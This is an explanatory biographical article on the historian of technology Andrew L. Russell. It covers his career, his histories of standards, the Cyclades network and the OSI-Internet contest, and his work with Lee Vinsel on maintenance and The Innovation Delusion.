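# Andrew L. Russell, historian of technology: his career, books and the Maintainers network

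## Who is Andrew L. Russell, and how did he become a historian of technology?

Andrew L. Russell is an American historian of technology and the provost, or chief academic officer, of SUNY Polytechnic Institute, a public university in Utica, New York. He became provost in May 2024, after some months as interim provost (SUNY Poly, 2024). He writes about technical standards and computer networks, and his main book on them is *Open Standards and the Digital Age* (2014). General readers are more likely to know him for *The Innovation Delusion* (2020), in which he and the historian Lee Vinsel argue that societies overvalue innovation and neglect maintenance, the work of keeping existing things working.

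Historians of technology study how people made, used, governed and maintained technologies, not just the people who invented them. Thomas Hughes, a leading historian of electric power, pointed out that a light bulb is no use without wires, a generating station, fuel, managers and a sales force. Customers also had to want the electricity. In the early 1900s, electrical utilities gave appliances to housewives to get them to use power at home, as Vinsel recounts in the blog post *Sandy Studies 3* (2012).

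Science and technology studies (STS), a neighboring field, uses history, sociology and related methods to study science and technology as social activities. Russell's Standards University profile, *Andrew L. Russell, Ph.D*, defines STS as the study of the "feedback loops" by which social forces shape research and engineering, which in turn change society. Russell earned his doctorate in the history of technology and later ran an STS program.

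A standard is an agreed specification that lets products or systems from different makers work together. For example, a laptop from one company can connect to a Wi-Fi router from another because both companies follow the same published description of the radio signals. Engineers from competing firms and others wrote that description in a committee of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers. They submitted proposals, argued over drafts, responded to objections and voted, and the committee moved ahead only when a large majority agreed. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but its laptops will then connect to almost no Wi-Fi routers.

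That procedure is consensus standardization, in which committees of interested parties set a standard by broad agreement. Otherwise, one dominant firm or a government might impose it. Each firm on a committee would like a standard that suits its own products, so the process involves politics as well as engineering, and the politics drew Russell to the subject. On his research page, he describes technology as a way to study how people "act collectively to govern themselves", and one question he thinks standards raise is how much cooperation competitors need before they can compete at all.

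### Training

Russell earned a B.A. in history from Vassar College in 1996. Before graduate school, he worked for two years in the Harvard Information Infrastructure Project at the university's school of government, according to the IT History Society's *Dr. Andrew L Russell*, a profile from his postdoctoral year. He thus came to the history of networks through public policy, and he kept his interest in policy when he enrolled at the University of Colorado at Boulder in 1999.

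Russell began working on Internet standards, his later subject, before he finished his M.A. at Colorado in 2003. His curriculum vitae lists his fields for the degree as American political and diplomatic history, cultural and intellectual history, and telecommunications law and policy (Russell, 2025). The university's telecommunications department gave him a fellowship in 2002, and that fall he was a teaching assistant for a course on the economics and policy of the industry. He was giving papers on the Internet's origins by 2001. In June 2002 he spoke at a conference in Granada on the politics of Internet standards between 1973 and 1992, and the next year he took up a dispute over patents at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web.

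Russell began his Ph.D. in the history of science, medicine and technology at Johns Hopkins University in 2003, with fields in business and economic history and the history of communications. His conference papers suggest that Hopkins mostly led him to study a longer period and take an interest in firms. His Colorado papers rarely go back before the 1950s, but by June 2006 he was speaking about P. G. Agnew and the consensus principle in American industrial standards, and organizing a panel on how standards were set between 1900 and 1950. The following year he gave a paper on the Bell System, the telephone monopoly run by AT&T, in the 1920s and 1930s.

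Russell drew on both halves in his dissertation, "'Industrial Legislatures': Consensus Standardization in the Second and Third Industrial Revolutions", which he completed in 2007. Historians call the age of electricity, the telephone and mass production the Second Industrial Revolution, and the age of computing and digital networks the Third. The "legislatures" are standards committees, which make rules for an industry much as a parliament does for a country. In his published summary, *Industrial Legislatures* (2009), Russell describes a study of four networks: AT&T's telephone system, the Internet, digital cellular telephony and the World Wide Web. He wanted to know who had authority over each network's standards, and how that authority passed from the managers of a monopoly to engineers on industry committees.

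A paper with the same main title as Russell's dissertation won first place in the 2006 World Standards Day competition. The Charles Babbage Institute, a center for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota, supported his last year of writing with its Tomash Fellowship. In 2009 he was a finalist for the Herman E. Krooss Prize, for the best dissertation in business history, and presented the work in the prize's plenary session at the Business History Conference in Milan. He has always had readers among standards engineers as well as historians, and recognition from both is uncommon for a doctoral thesis in the humanities.

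From 2007 to 2008, Russell held a postdoctoral fellowship at Duke University's John Hope Franklin Humanities Institute, where he began studying the history of modularity, the practice of building a system from separate parts that fit together in fixed ways. According to his IT History Society profile, he planned to trace how modular principles began in architecture and how computer scientists, economists and scholars of organizations then adopted them. The topic was closely related to his dissertation, because parts made by different people fit together only if someone has fixed the connections between them in advance. He published the results in the journal *Information & Culture* in 2012.

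### Stevens Institute of Technology

In 2008 Russell became an assistant professor of history at Stevens Institute of Technology, an engineering-centered university in Hoboken, New Jersey. He rose to associate professor in 2014 and left for SUNY Poly in 2016.

Much of the job was ordinary history teaching. According to his CV, he taught one half or the other of the United States history survey every fall and spring term from fall 2009 to fall 2015. He also taught courses closer to his research, including Computers & Society, Technology & Society in America and Industrial America. In spring 2013 he began teaching Research and Innovation Policy to undergraduates and graduate students, about three years before he and Vinsel published their first well-known essay against the cult of innovation.

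In 2012 he became director of the college's new Program in Science and Technology Studies. He lists his duties there as designing a B.S. in science, technology and society and a B.A. in science communication, recruiting and advising students, running public events, and chairing three faculty searches in three years.

In his last post at Stevens, from May 2015 to June 2016, Russell headed the College of Arts and Letters. His CV gives his title as "Chief Academic Officer" of the college, but SUNY Poly's announcement of his next job, *CNY a return home for new Dean of Arts and Sciences*, called him "Interim Dean". He describes doing the work of a dean, overseeing 40 faculty, eight administrative staff and more than 100 students in eight majors, on an annual budget of $2.6 million. It was the first time he had run anything larger than a program, and he has been an administrator ever since.

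### The start of the work with Lee Vinsel

Vinsel arrived at Stevens in the late summer of 2012, just as Russell was taking over the STS program. He had a doctorate in history and policy from Carnegie Mellon University and had been a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. His main interest there was how societies use formal and informal rules to limit technological risks, according to the *Lee Vinsel* page of Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society. His main case study, the regulation of cars, became his first book, *Moving Violations* (2019). He left Stevens for Virginia Tech in the fall of 2017, according to a Carnegie Mellon alumni page, and is now an associate professor in its Department of Science, Technology and Society (Virginia Tech, *Lee Vinsel*). He also hosts *Peoples & Things*, a podcast about human life with technology (Places Journal, *Lee Vinsel*).

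The two men found each other useful because Russell knew how private committees make standards and Vinsel knew how governments make them. On November 10, 2012, within about three months of Vinsel's arrival, they gave a joint paper at the Wharton School in Philadelphia on how standards interact with routines, the settled ways an organization does its daily work. They gave a second version the following April, using one case from Russell's field, AT&T in the 1920s, and one from Vinsel's, automobile emissions in the 1970s.

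Hurricane Sandy flooded Hoboken after Vinsel arrived but before the first of those papers. At the start of November 2012, much of the city had no electricity, many students were living on campus or in dark apartments, and Vinsel was writing blog posts from a room at the university. He and another colleague, James McClellan, held a discussion group for students on what the storm had shown them about technology. In *Sandy Studies 3*, his account of the discussion, Vinsel emphasizes how much each system depends on the others. Seawater may have corroded the local electrical substation, and replacement parts would have to come by road or rail, which the storm had also shut down. He had heard of a refinery farther north that was full of gasoline during a fuel shortage but had no electricity to pump it out.

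Russell and Vinsel then organized two public panels at Stevens, and Russell chaired both. The first, on November 28, put the hurricane "in perspective" through science and technology studies, and the second, on April 3, 2013, covered science, politics and social justice. Neither of them seems to date their later interest in maintenance to the storm. But under a photograph of the clean-up in his November post, Vinsel had asked, "Has Anyone Written a History of the Street Sweeper?", a question much like those the two would put to their whole field a few years later.

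In 2013 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States agency for measurement and standards, awarded Stevens $119,048 for Russell and Vinsel's larger joint project, "Design for Standardization", with Russell as principal investigator and Vinsel as his deputy. The two men thought engineering students met standards in their technical courses but learned little about who writes them or why firms fight over them. In their final report, *Design for Standardization*, Russell and Vinsel (2016) said they aimed to teach students what they would need to know about standards to design successful technologies, and to encourage them to take part in setting standards during their careers.

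The main product was a seminar, Standardization and Society, which they taught together in the fall of 2014 to 19 students, most of them engineering majors. In the first session, before any reading, the students played a game simulating a standards negotiation, each taking the part of a different interested party. The game was meant to raise the questions of who decides to make something standard, how anyone enforces it, and what a person who dislikes it can do. Later sessions covered car safety rules, the computer industry's "standards wars", and the health and aging standards that life insurers use to sort their customers. At the end of term, the teachers asked the same questions about two other standards, course evaluations and grades.

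Thirteen of the students filled in a questionnaire, and all of them reported that they had learned how standards are made and what part they play in daily life. The class was small and the students were answering their own teachers, which may have made their answers more favorable. The questionnaire also didn't measure whether any of them later joined a standards committee. One student won first place in a national student paper competition on standards in 2015, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

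The other half of the plan failed, as Russell and Vinsel acknowledged in their report. They had meant to write teaching modules for the "Design Spine", which NIST, in *Stevens Institute of Technology* (2018), describes as a sequence of eight courses for engineering majors. The engineering departments were keen at first but lost interest. The historians offered multimedia material and simulation games, but the engineers replied that a simple online quiz would do. In another department, the one willing collaborator left the university. Russell and Vinsel, who had spent years studying how standards spread, concluded that it is risky to propose changes to courses another department controls. They also concluded that teaching materials that work in one place often do not work elsewhere, perhaps because they depend so much on what the teacher knows.

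They described a conference on maintenance, repair and standardization, due to open at Stevens three weeks after the report's date, as one of the project's unplanned benefits. The conference was the first meeting of the Maintainers.

### SIGCIS

During these years Russell also took on work for the Special Interest Group for Computers, Information and Society (SIGCIS), the main international association of historians of computing and part of the Society for the History of Technology. According to SIGCIS's published history, the group first met in 1987, partly because computing sessions kept clashing with electrical history sessions at the society's meetings and the computing people wanted more say over the schedule. About a dozen people attended in the early days. The group now runs its own meetings and awards one prize for the best book and another, the Mahoney Prize, for the best article.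 Russell and the French historian Valérie Schafer won the Mahoney Prize in 2016.

He gave a plenary talk at the 2011 SIGCIS workshop, chaired the 2012 workshop, and in 2014 succeeded Thomas Haigh as chair of SIGCIS. In 2020 Russell announced that Melanie Swalwell, a scholar of digital media heritage in Melbourne, would join him as co-chair from September 1. In February 2023 he told members that he was stepping down. A couple of months earlier he had become officer-in-charge of SUNY Poly, in effect its interim president, and he wrote that this left him "little choice but to pull back". Swalwell stayed on until 2025, when Morgan Ames of the University of California, Berkeley, replaced her as co-chair, according to a report to members by Petrick and Ames. The September 2025 revision of Russell's CV and SIGCIS's list of past and present chairs are out of date, as both still list him as chair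 from 2014 to the "present".

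## What do his histories of standards and computer networks argue?

In *Open Standards and the Digital Age* (2014), Russell traces openness, a founding value of today's networks, to engineers in the United States and Europe who took up the word in the 1970s and 1980s while trying to design networks free of centralized control. They used it to express their belief in enterprise, innovation and democratic participation. He also thinks the word hides how heavily the Internet and other "open" systems still depend on hierarchy.

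In the book's introduction, Russell asks who designed digital systems and what they were objecting to. He rejects as too simple the usual popular account, in which digital technology came first and made society more open. He uses "ideology" neutrally, to mean a worldview about how politics and society should work. He takes "critique" from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who called it "the art of not being governed quite so much", and extends it to building things. On this view, an engineer who designs a network with no central operator is criticizing the telephone company, even if he never mentions the company.

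### Openness and the industrial legislatures

Russell begins the American history of openness in 1765, with the Stamp Act. Parliament required colonists to print newspapers, contracts, wills and playing cards on stamped paper, which they could buy only from appointed agents. The tax was small, but colonists objected to paying it without their consent. Russell points out that the act also imposed a standard material and a monopoly supplier on printers, lawyers and merchants. An open press suited most printers, who cared more about selling newspapers and books than about liberty. He finds a similar mixture of principle and commercial interest in the "Open Door" policy at the turn of the twentieth century, when American diplomats asked the imperial powers to respect China's territory, partly to protect American business there. By 1950, Karl Popper had written about open societies, and the biologist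 Ludwig von Bertalanffy about open systems, meaning systems that exchange material with their surroundings.

Stuart Shapiro (2015), in a review for *Information & Culture*, doubts that an idea as broad as openness can serve as an ideology, since people in each setting gave it their own meaning. He has a point, because a living cell is an open system in Bertalanffy's sense, but that sense has no bearing on who may join a standards committee. Russell's examples explain why the word appealed to Americans better than they explain why engineers chose one network design over another. To explain those choices, Russell turns to the institutions that made standards.

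In the nineteenth century, American trade associations and engineering societies issued many standards that overlapped or conflicted. The American Engineering Standards Committee, founded in 1918, tried to reconcile them through what its members called the consensus principle, which held that each group with a stake in a standard should have representatives and that the work should follow a fair procedure. The committee became the American Standards Association in 1928 and is now the American National Standards Institute.

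Russell calls such committees "industrial legislatures", the phrase in his dissertation's title, because they had representatives and rules of procedure. His 2006 paper *Industrial Legislatures* connects them with American traditions of voluntarism and local control, and with a preference for coordinating business privately. The comparison is weakest in how members are chosen, because a legislature has an electorate, while somebody has to decide who counts as an interested party to a standard for screw threads. Shapiro notes that the consensus principle did not settle this.

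Russell found that the Bell System, a private monopoly, also set some of its standards by consensus, even though AT&T could set them for its own companies. Many standards came out of discussion across the system, and the local companies usually adopted them after some persuasion. Bell engineers also joined outside committees when the company's interests were at stake. The contrast between central control and committees was therefore less sharp than the engineers who later attacked AT&T suggested.

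Russell follows those attacks, and similar ones on IBM, from the 1930s to the 1970s. He includes commercial rivals among the critics, describing firms that sold machines to customers IBM had neglected as making a "competitive critique". Shapiro calls this a stretch, and it probably is. If every rival product is a critique, the term no longer distinguishes engineers who objected to central control from those who saw a business opportunity.

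Other reviewers were warmer. James Cortada, in the *American Historical Review*, called it "an important book" and recommended it to historians of business and American society as well as of computing. The economist Shane Greenstein (2015), in *Networking Standards and Russell's Revisionism*, read it as combining two scholarly stories. The revisionism in Greenstein's title mostly concerns computer networks, where Russell gives the losers much more space than earlier historians had.

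### Datagrams, virtual circuits and Cyclades

In the 1960s, Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in England independently invented packet switching. With this method, a computer cuts a message into small blocks, or packets, and sends them over shared lines. Engineers in the 1970s disagreed about how the packets should travel.

Suppose a computer in Paris sends a message to Grenoble in three packets. In a datagram network, each packet carries its destination's full address, and every switch forwards it by whichever line seems best at that moment. Packets 1 and 3 might go through Lyon while packet 2 goes through Toulouse and arrives last, or never arrives. The Grenoble computer puts the packets in order and has the Paris computer resend any that are missing.

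With a virtual circuit, the Paris computer first requests a connection from the network. The switches in Paris, Lyon and Grenoble set up a path and record it under a number. All three packets carry that number, follow the same path and arrive in order, and the network handles errors along the way. If the Lyon switch breaks down, the connection fails and the computers have to set up another, whereas datagrams can go through Toulouse instead.

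The choice between virtual circuits and datagrams also affected who made money. A telephone company using virtual circuits sells reliable delivery, while one using datagrams sells little more than the use of its lines and leaves its customers' computers to make delivery reliable. Europe's state telephone monopolies could charge more for the reliable service, as James Pelkey explains in his online *History of Computer Communications*, and European computer makers such as Siemens and Olivetti feared losing much of the communications business to the monopolies.

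*In the Shadow of ARPANET and Internet* (Russell and Schafer 2014) tells the story of Louis Pouzin, the French engineer who built his network, Cyclades, on datagrams. The project came out of national anxiety about computers. In 1964 the French manufacturer Bull had merged with General Electric, and the United States had refused to sell France the large machines it needed to develop a nuclear bomb. President de Gaulle launched a plan in 1966 to support French computing. In 1969 a group of French engineers visited the University of California, Los Angeles, soon to be the first node of the ARPANET, the American Defense Department's packet-switching network.

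Maurice Allègre, who headed the government's computing delegation, wanted a French network. Most of the database users at two meetings in 1971 were skeptical about linking different kinds of computers, but he went ahead. He put the project at IRIA, a research institute mainly interested in applied mathematics. Pouzin later explained the choice as a matter of "square meters", because IRIA had spare offices.

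Pouzin started work in November 1971 with a visit to the ARPANET's builders, and came home wanting something simpler. Davies had simulated datagram networks but not built one. Pouzin saw no technical reason for two layers of end-to-end checking, and he knew he could not make the telephone authority take responsibility for errors or the order of packets. In Pelkey's account, the switches only forwarded datagrams, and the computers at each end checked and reassembled the messages. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn drew on this design in the protocol they published in 1974, which became the basis of TCP/IP.

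Meanwhile, the French telephone authority was building its own packet network, which used virtual circuits. Pouzin and Cerf also belonged to the International Network Working Group, whose members agreed on a datagram protocol in 1975 and took it to the CCITT, the international body for telephone standards. The telephone engineers who dominated the CCITT rejected the protocol as risky and untested. The next year, the CCITT published X.25, a standard for virtual circuits. Pouzin remarked that the telephone engineers accepted packet switching "as long as it looks just like circuit switching", and he complained at conferences about national monopolies. French officials cut off his team's funding and, by 1979, had split up the team.

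Russell and Schafer propose "networking history", in which historians study what people were trying to do at the time, including the projects that failed. They do not want readers to treat Cyclades as a step toward the Internet. Russell had interviewed Pouzin and several other French networking engineers in Paris in April 2012 and deposited the interviews at the Charles Babbage Institute. Engineers whose project lost its funding are not neutral witnesses, particularly more than thirty years later, but the CCITT's decision and the loss of funding can be established without relying on anyone's memory.

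### OSI against the Internet

Many veterans of the 1975 defeat tried again through OSI, the international effort to set open network standards. Russell has written at length three times about OSI's contest with the Internet, and he changed his mind after the first.

In *"Rough Consensus and Running Code" and the Internet-OSI Standards War* (2006), Russell argued that historians admired the Internet engineers' technology but overlooked their "bureaucratic innovations", the new ways they found to make decisions. He used OSI mainly as a foil because it appeared that way in the Internet sources he was reading. After publication, OSI veterans began writing to him, including John Day, who had worked on both sides and told him he had missed much of the story. Russell told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2013 that it took him "a while to cool down".

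Russell then interviewed people from the OSI side. His list of deposited oral histories includes only one interview from before 2006, with the Internet engineer David Mills. The list then has interviews with Charles Bachman, OSI's first chairman, in 2011 and with eight people in Paris and Liège in April 2012. These interviews and the Babbage Institute's archives are the main new evidence in his essay *OSI: The Internet That Wasn't* (2013) and in the 2014 book's account of OSI.

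OSI began in 1977, when British computer companies proposed a new committee at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They wanted to make computers from different makers work together and to compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. Bachman, an American database expert, divided the work of a network into seven layers, from the cables at the bottom to applications such as e-mail at the top. Different committees could then work on different layers. Delegates had to agree on each proposal at four stages: working draft, draft proposed standard, draft standard and international standard.

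The first full meeting lasted three days in early 1978 and drew dozens of delegates from ten countries, all with business interests to protect. IBM's representatives were good at exploiting the quarrels among them. Day recalled that "IBM played them like a violin." The computer engineers wanted datagrams and the telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits. Neither group would give way, so OSI included both as options. That kept the alliance together but made the standards longer and more complicated. The delegates also argued over wording, such as whether a standard should say "will comply" or "should comply".

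For some years OSI seemed able to survive these problems. ISO published the seven-layer model as an international standard in 1984, and European governments and the big computer makers backed it. In 1985 the National Research Council recommended that the US Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP, move to OSI. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers after August 1990. A firm with incompatible machines in dozens of factories, such as General Motors, had good reason to wait for OSI. The Internet was still a research network, and its managers kept commercial traffic off the government-subsidized backbone until 1992.

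The Internet's designers worked quite differently. Cerf left the international committees in late 1975, discouraged, and joined Kahn at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. There they developed TCP/IP with a small community of the agency's contractors. ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency also paid researchers to put the protocols into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. Unlike an ISO committee, ARPA could force its contractors to adopt the protocols. On January 1, 1983, it stopped supporting the old ARPANET protocol, so they had to switch to TCP/IP or lose their connection.

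Russell concludes that OSI failed largely because it was so open. Any interested party had a right to take part, including those that gained from delay. The Internet's designers had one patron and could move faster. Two of his chapter titles contrast "the Limits of Democratic Design" with "the Advantages of Autocratic Design". Price also mattered, since anyone could implement TCP/IP for free, while manufacturers had to buy OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate, "but it is expensive".

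The essay set off a long argument on the Internet-history mailing list, where many of the engineers involved still write. Noel Chiappa (2013) thought it "pretty accurate" but too concerned with the standards process. TCP/IP had a head start in users, and people join the network that already has the people they want to reach, so each newcomer gives the next one more reason to join.

Dave Crocker (2013), who had managed the development of commercial TCP/IP and OSI software in the late 1980s, was harsher, and said Russell had missed the real lessons. He argued that TCP/IP had useful code in service, while OSI had very little. When his company asked customers what help they needed moving from TCP/IP to OSI, the customers, including ISO itself, wanted help moving from OSI to TCP/IP. Crocker thought both sides had serious engineers with long lists of requirements, but the OSI committees tried to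 satisfy every requirement, while the Internet engineers identified the ones the lists had in common and delivered those first.

Much of this fits Russell's account. A committee that gives every interested party a say tends to combine all their wish lists, and the years this takes give a rival time to find users. But Russell also describes the subsidies and free software that helped TCP/IP, so on his own evidence, a faster OSI might also have lost.

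Crocker made a more damaging objection in April 2026, after another engineer, Andrew Sullivan, summarized the 2014 book on the list. Crocker (2026) replied that central funding did not mean central decisions, because the ARPA contractors were very independent and had to persuade each other from day to day. He also denied that OSI was more open than the Internet effort. Internet engineers worked largely by e-mail, their drafts were free to read, and from about 1987 anyone could join in. OSI's participants met face to face, and access to their meetings and documents was restricted.

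Russell and Crocker partly mean different things by openness. OSI's rules gave competing firms and countries a formal voice, which ARPA's contractors did not have to give anyone. But a programmer without an employer's backing could read an Internet draft and send in a correction, which would have been much harder with OSI. "Autocratic" is a poor description of how the Internet's engineers worked by the late 1980s, though it fits the ultimatum of 1983 much better. Shapiro drew a similar lesson from the book, that a standards process can be too open or not open enough, and that success seems to have depended on having the right amount of openness at the right time.

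### The revolt of 1992

By 1992 the Internet was outgrowing its addressing system. IP version 4 uses 32-bit addresses, which limits it to about 4.3 billion of them. Engineers also worried about how switches would keep track of routes to so many networks. OSI's committees had already produced a datagram protocol with much longer addresses, the ConnectionLess Network Protocol (CLNP). At a meeting in Kobe, Japan, the Internet Activities Board, a small group of senior engineers, chose CLNP as the basis for a replacement for IP version 4.

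The Internet Engineering Task Force, the much larger body that developed the Internet's standards, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that July. In the 2013 essay, Russell writes that hundreds of engineers "howled in protest" and then sacked their leaders "for their heresy". He presents this "palace revolt" as the classic example of Internet engineers rejecting good ideas because they came from OSI. Some Internet engineers were certainly prejudiced against OSI. One of them, Marshall Rose, had written in a 1990 textbook that his community did its best to ignore OSI, whose technology was "ugly in comparison".

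David Clark of MIT spoke at the end of the fourth day, after a series of tense sessions. Russell's chapter on the Internet quotes Clark's slides, in which he warned about security and the strains of growth before giving the engineers their motto. They rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Rough consensus lets a group proceed without unanimity once most members strongly agree and it has considered the objections. Running code means someone has shown that the idea works. Russell sees the motto as a return to the consensus principle of the old American committees. But it came from a community that owed much of its success to top-down decisions, and Shapiro observes that most of the people cheering missed the irony.

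Crocker, who was on the task force's steering group at the time, called the essay's version a "gross mischaracterization" and thought CLNP had had a reasonable chance against its competitors. He said the engineers were angry because the board had cut short their own evaluation, after years of frustration with how it used its authority. Day replied that the rules of the contest had ruled out CLNP from the start. Crocker answered that this was not so before Kobe, and that until then the debate had been healthy and CLNP had held up well on its merits. He also said that only personal respect for the board's members stopped the engineers from disbanding it, though they took away much of its power.

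The best witness is probably Brian Carpenter (2013), because he supported CLNP when the search for a new protocol began. He remembered that some engineers cared very much about keeping control of the Internet's basic protocol, though he would not call it a rule. A proposal based on CLNP stayed in the technical evaluation until May 1994, when he drafted a review finding that it failed several important requirements. The engineers chose what became IP version 6 instead.

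Two years of evaluation are hard to reconcile with Russell's claim that the Internet community rejected any technical insight from OSI. The engineers' anger at the board fits his 2006 article better than his 2013 essay. In the article, he interpreted the motto as a statement of both political and technical values, and that interpretation would lead one to expect a revolt over who gets to decide.

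### Entrepreneurs and administrators

Russell's next book after *Open Standards* was *Ada's Legacy* (2015), a collection on Ada Lovelace that he edited with Robin Hammerman. In 1843, Lovelace published notes on Charles Babbage's proposed calculating engine. The contributors trace her influence from Victorian mathematics to modern computing culture, including the programming language named after her.

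He returned to networks with Pelkey and Loring Robbins in *Circuits, Packets, and Protocols* (2022). The book draws on more than 80 interviews with engineers, founders and investors. Pelkey recorded most of the interviews in 1988. The interviewees include Baran, Cerf, Pouzin and Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet and a founder of the networking company 3Com.

The story starts in 1968, when the Federal Communications Commission ruled that customers could attach other companies' equipment to AT&T's telephone network. The ruling let small firms sell devices for sending computer data over telephone lines, a market that AT&T and IBM had seemed likely to divide between them. American revenues from computer communications grew from about $46 million in 1970 to $4.9 billion in 1988, according to the timeline in *The Internet That Wasn't*. Companies sold this equipment while the standards committees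 were still arguing, and many of the companies failed. Russell's earlier work is mostly about engineers on committees and in government-funded laboratories, but here he and his co-authors also cover the people who had to make a living from the results.

The interviews' main strength is their date. In 1988 OSI still looked likely to win, so the speakers could not shape their stories around the Internet's victory, as people interviewed in 2012 could. But founders have reasons to flatter their own companies, and the interviews predate OSI's collapse and the opening of the Internet to commerce.

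In "Financial and Administrative Infrastructure for the Early Internet" (*Technology and Culture*, 2018), Russell and the historian Bradley Fidler study another neglected group, the people who did financial and administrative work at the Defense Communications Agency. The agency took over the daily running of the ARPANET from ARPA in 1975, and they treat this work as a form of network maintenance. Histories of the Internet usually concentrate on the people who designed its protocols, but a network also needs people to pay for the lines, manage the contracts and decide who may connect. Russell had been making the same criticism of the history of technology as a whole for more than two years when the article came out.

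## What did Russell and Vinsel argue about innovation and maintenance, and what did they build?

The criticism started as a joke. In 2014 Walter Isaacson published *The Innovators*, a popular history that credits the digital revolution to "Hackers, Geniuses, and Geeks". Vinsel (2019) recalled in *Happy 5th Birthday, Maintainers* that on October 29 of that year Russell sent an email proposing a reply called *The Maintainers*. Its heroes would be "Bureaucrats, Standards Engineers, and Introverts" whose technologies more or less work most of the time. By then, Russell had spent more than ten years studying such people.

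By March 2015 there was a mailing list to discuss the idea. Fidler (2015) introduced himself to the list in a message titled *the maintainers* and supported another member's call for a conference in 2016. He and Russell were already working on their article about the early Internet's administrators.

The conference ran from April 7 to 9, 2016, at Stevens. More than 40 scholars had answered a call for papers on what would be at stake if scholarship turned from innovation to maintenance. In *Registration now open*, Russell announced Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of household technology, as the keynote speaker. That week Russell and Vinsel published the essay "Hail the Maintainers" in the online magazine *Aeon*. Morris (2016) reported on both the conference and the essay for *Fortune* in *Why We Should Be Less Innovative*, and in France, *Le Monde* covered the conference. The P2P Foundation's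 blog ran a long extract from the essay as *A critique of innovation*, crediting only Russell.

### "Hail the Maintainers"

Economists use "innovation" for the spread of new things and practices, whether good or bad. Russell and Vinsel point out in *Hail the maintainers* that, by this definition, crack cocaine was a highly successful innovation of the 1980s, with plenty of entrepreneurs and revenue. Yet people talk about innovation as if it were good in itself, like love or courage. Russell and Vinsel call this talk "innovation-speak" and offer three ways to think about technology without it.

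First, Russell and Vinsel argue that technology is not the same as innovation, since most of the technology people use on an ordinary day is old. They cite the historian David Edgerton, who found in *The Shock of the Old* that electric fans and many car parts had hardly changed in a century. Historians who study technology in use also have to look far beyond California, since people in poor countries use and repair machines too.

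Second, people who stop looking for novelty can see how much they rely on infrastructure. Russell and Vinsel interpret train crashes, bridge failures and urban floods as signs of a dysfunctional political system, a frayed safety net and a national fascination with "flashy, shiny, trivial things". They are impatient with scholars who respond by writing philosophical reflections on golf balls.

Their third point is that most human work is upkeep, such as laundry, trash removal and cooking, while inventors and innovators make up, by their rough guess, perhaps one percent of the workforce. Women do much of this upkeep unpaid, so most of it is left out of gross domestic product (GDP). Cowan had shown in 1983 that washing machines and vacuum cleaners created more work for mothers, because standards of cleanliness rose too. Russell and Vinsel make a similar point about cybersecurity, which depends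 on night guards and the people who repair fences and card readers as well as programmers.

Little of this was new, and they credited their predecessors. Besides Edgerton and Cowan, they drew on the media scholar Steven Jackson, whose "broken world thinking" starts from the fact that things constantly fall apart. Others had already attacked the cult of innovation; the MIT Press Reader's *What's Wrong With Innovation?* dates the first sustained challenges to the early 2010s. Ferrigato and Balbi (2025), in *Toward a media maintenance approach (MEMA)*, describe maintenance as an established subject in the social sciences and humanities, though a rare one in media studies. Russell and Vinsel's contribution was mostly to turn scattered scholarship into a public argument against one way of talking about innovation, and to bring the scholars together.

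Russell and Vinsel made the case to their own profession in "After Innovation, Turn to Maintenance", published in *Technology and Culture* in 2018. They had evidence that earlier writers on technology paid more attention to maintenance than later historians did. In Places Journal's *Maintenance and Care*, Shannon Mattern quotes their finding that maintenance was "a near-constant topic" in the advice literature on new technologies between the 1870s and the 1920s.

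Edgerton reports that maintenance came to between 11 and 21 percent of Canada's GDP in the years when an economic survey there asked about it. Rich countries today spend only about 2 percent of GDP on research and development. The comparison mixes places and periods, but the gap is large enough to support the claim that historians have studied the smaller activity. The figures give much less support to the idea that society neglects maintenance, since Canada was spending more than a tenth of its income on it.

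### Innovation-speak and its history

Russell and Vinsel expanded the argument in *The Innovation Delusion*, published in September 2020. They criticize innovation-speak rather than innovation itself. A university that urges students to "disrupt" their campus is using innovation-speak, whether or not anything improves, while a company that brings out a better pump has innovated even if it never uses such language. In the book they call this talk "a sales pitch about a future that doesn't yet exist" (quoted in Pang 2020, *A Modest Proposal for Building the Future*).

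*Make Maintainers*, Russell and Vinsel's chapter on engineering education, traces this talk of innovation to several sources. Nineteenth-century Americans already admired inventors such as Edison, and companies later used their research laboratories for publicity. In the late 1950s and 1960s, economists including Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow proposed that technological change was an important cause of growth. By the late 1970s, advocates of "innovation policy" argued that governments could and should produce more innovation, partly because Americans feared Japanese competition. In 1980 the Bayh-Dole Act let researchers patent inventions they had made with federal money, and universities began to measure themselves by patents and grants.

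In Russell and Vinsel's account, fear led declining industrial towns to try to become the next Silicon Valley and established companies to pay consultants to save them from upstarts. Russell returned to innovation policy in "The Innovation Fantasy", which Boston Review published in 2021.

According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Innovation Delusion*, Russell and Vinsel argue that "failing faster" may work for people who make apps, since their failures are cheap, but is terrible advice for people who build physical things.

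### Deferred maintenance

According to getAbstract, Vinsel and Russell's book divides the life of a technology into innovation, maintenance and decay. An owner who postpones maintenance saves money this year, but the decay continues until a small repair becomes a large one and eventually the technology fails. Politicians have a particular reason to postpone maintenance, because they can cut a ribbon on a new bridge but get little credit for maintaining an old one.

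The book's clearest example is federal spending. According to Eurasia Review's *The Innovation Delusion*, the federal government paid for nearly 40 percent of new infrastructure projects in 2014, or $69 billion, but only 12 percent of operations and maintenance, or $27 billion. State and local governments therefore paid for a little over 60 percent of new projects and 88 percent of upkeep.

Suppose a bridge costs $100 million to build and $2 million a year to run and repair. At those average rates, the state and city would pay about $60 million to build it and another $88 million to maintain it over the next 50 years. The federal government would pay $40 million for construction and $12 million for upkeep. The officials who wanted the bridge will probably have left office when the upkeep bills arrive. If the state lets the bridge decay, it may get federal help to build another.

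The same figures imply that all levels of government together spent about $225 billion on operations and maintenance and about $175 billion on new projects. Operations include day-to-day running as well as repair, so spending on maintenance alone was lower than the first figure. Even so, American government as a whole did not share the federal government's preference for new projects.

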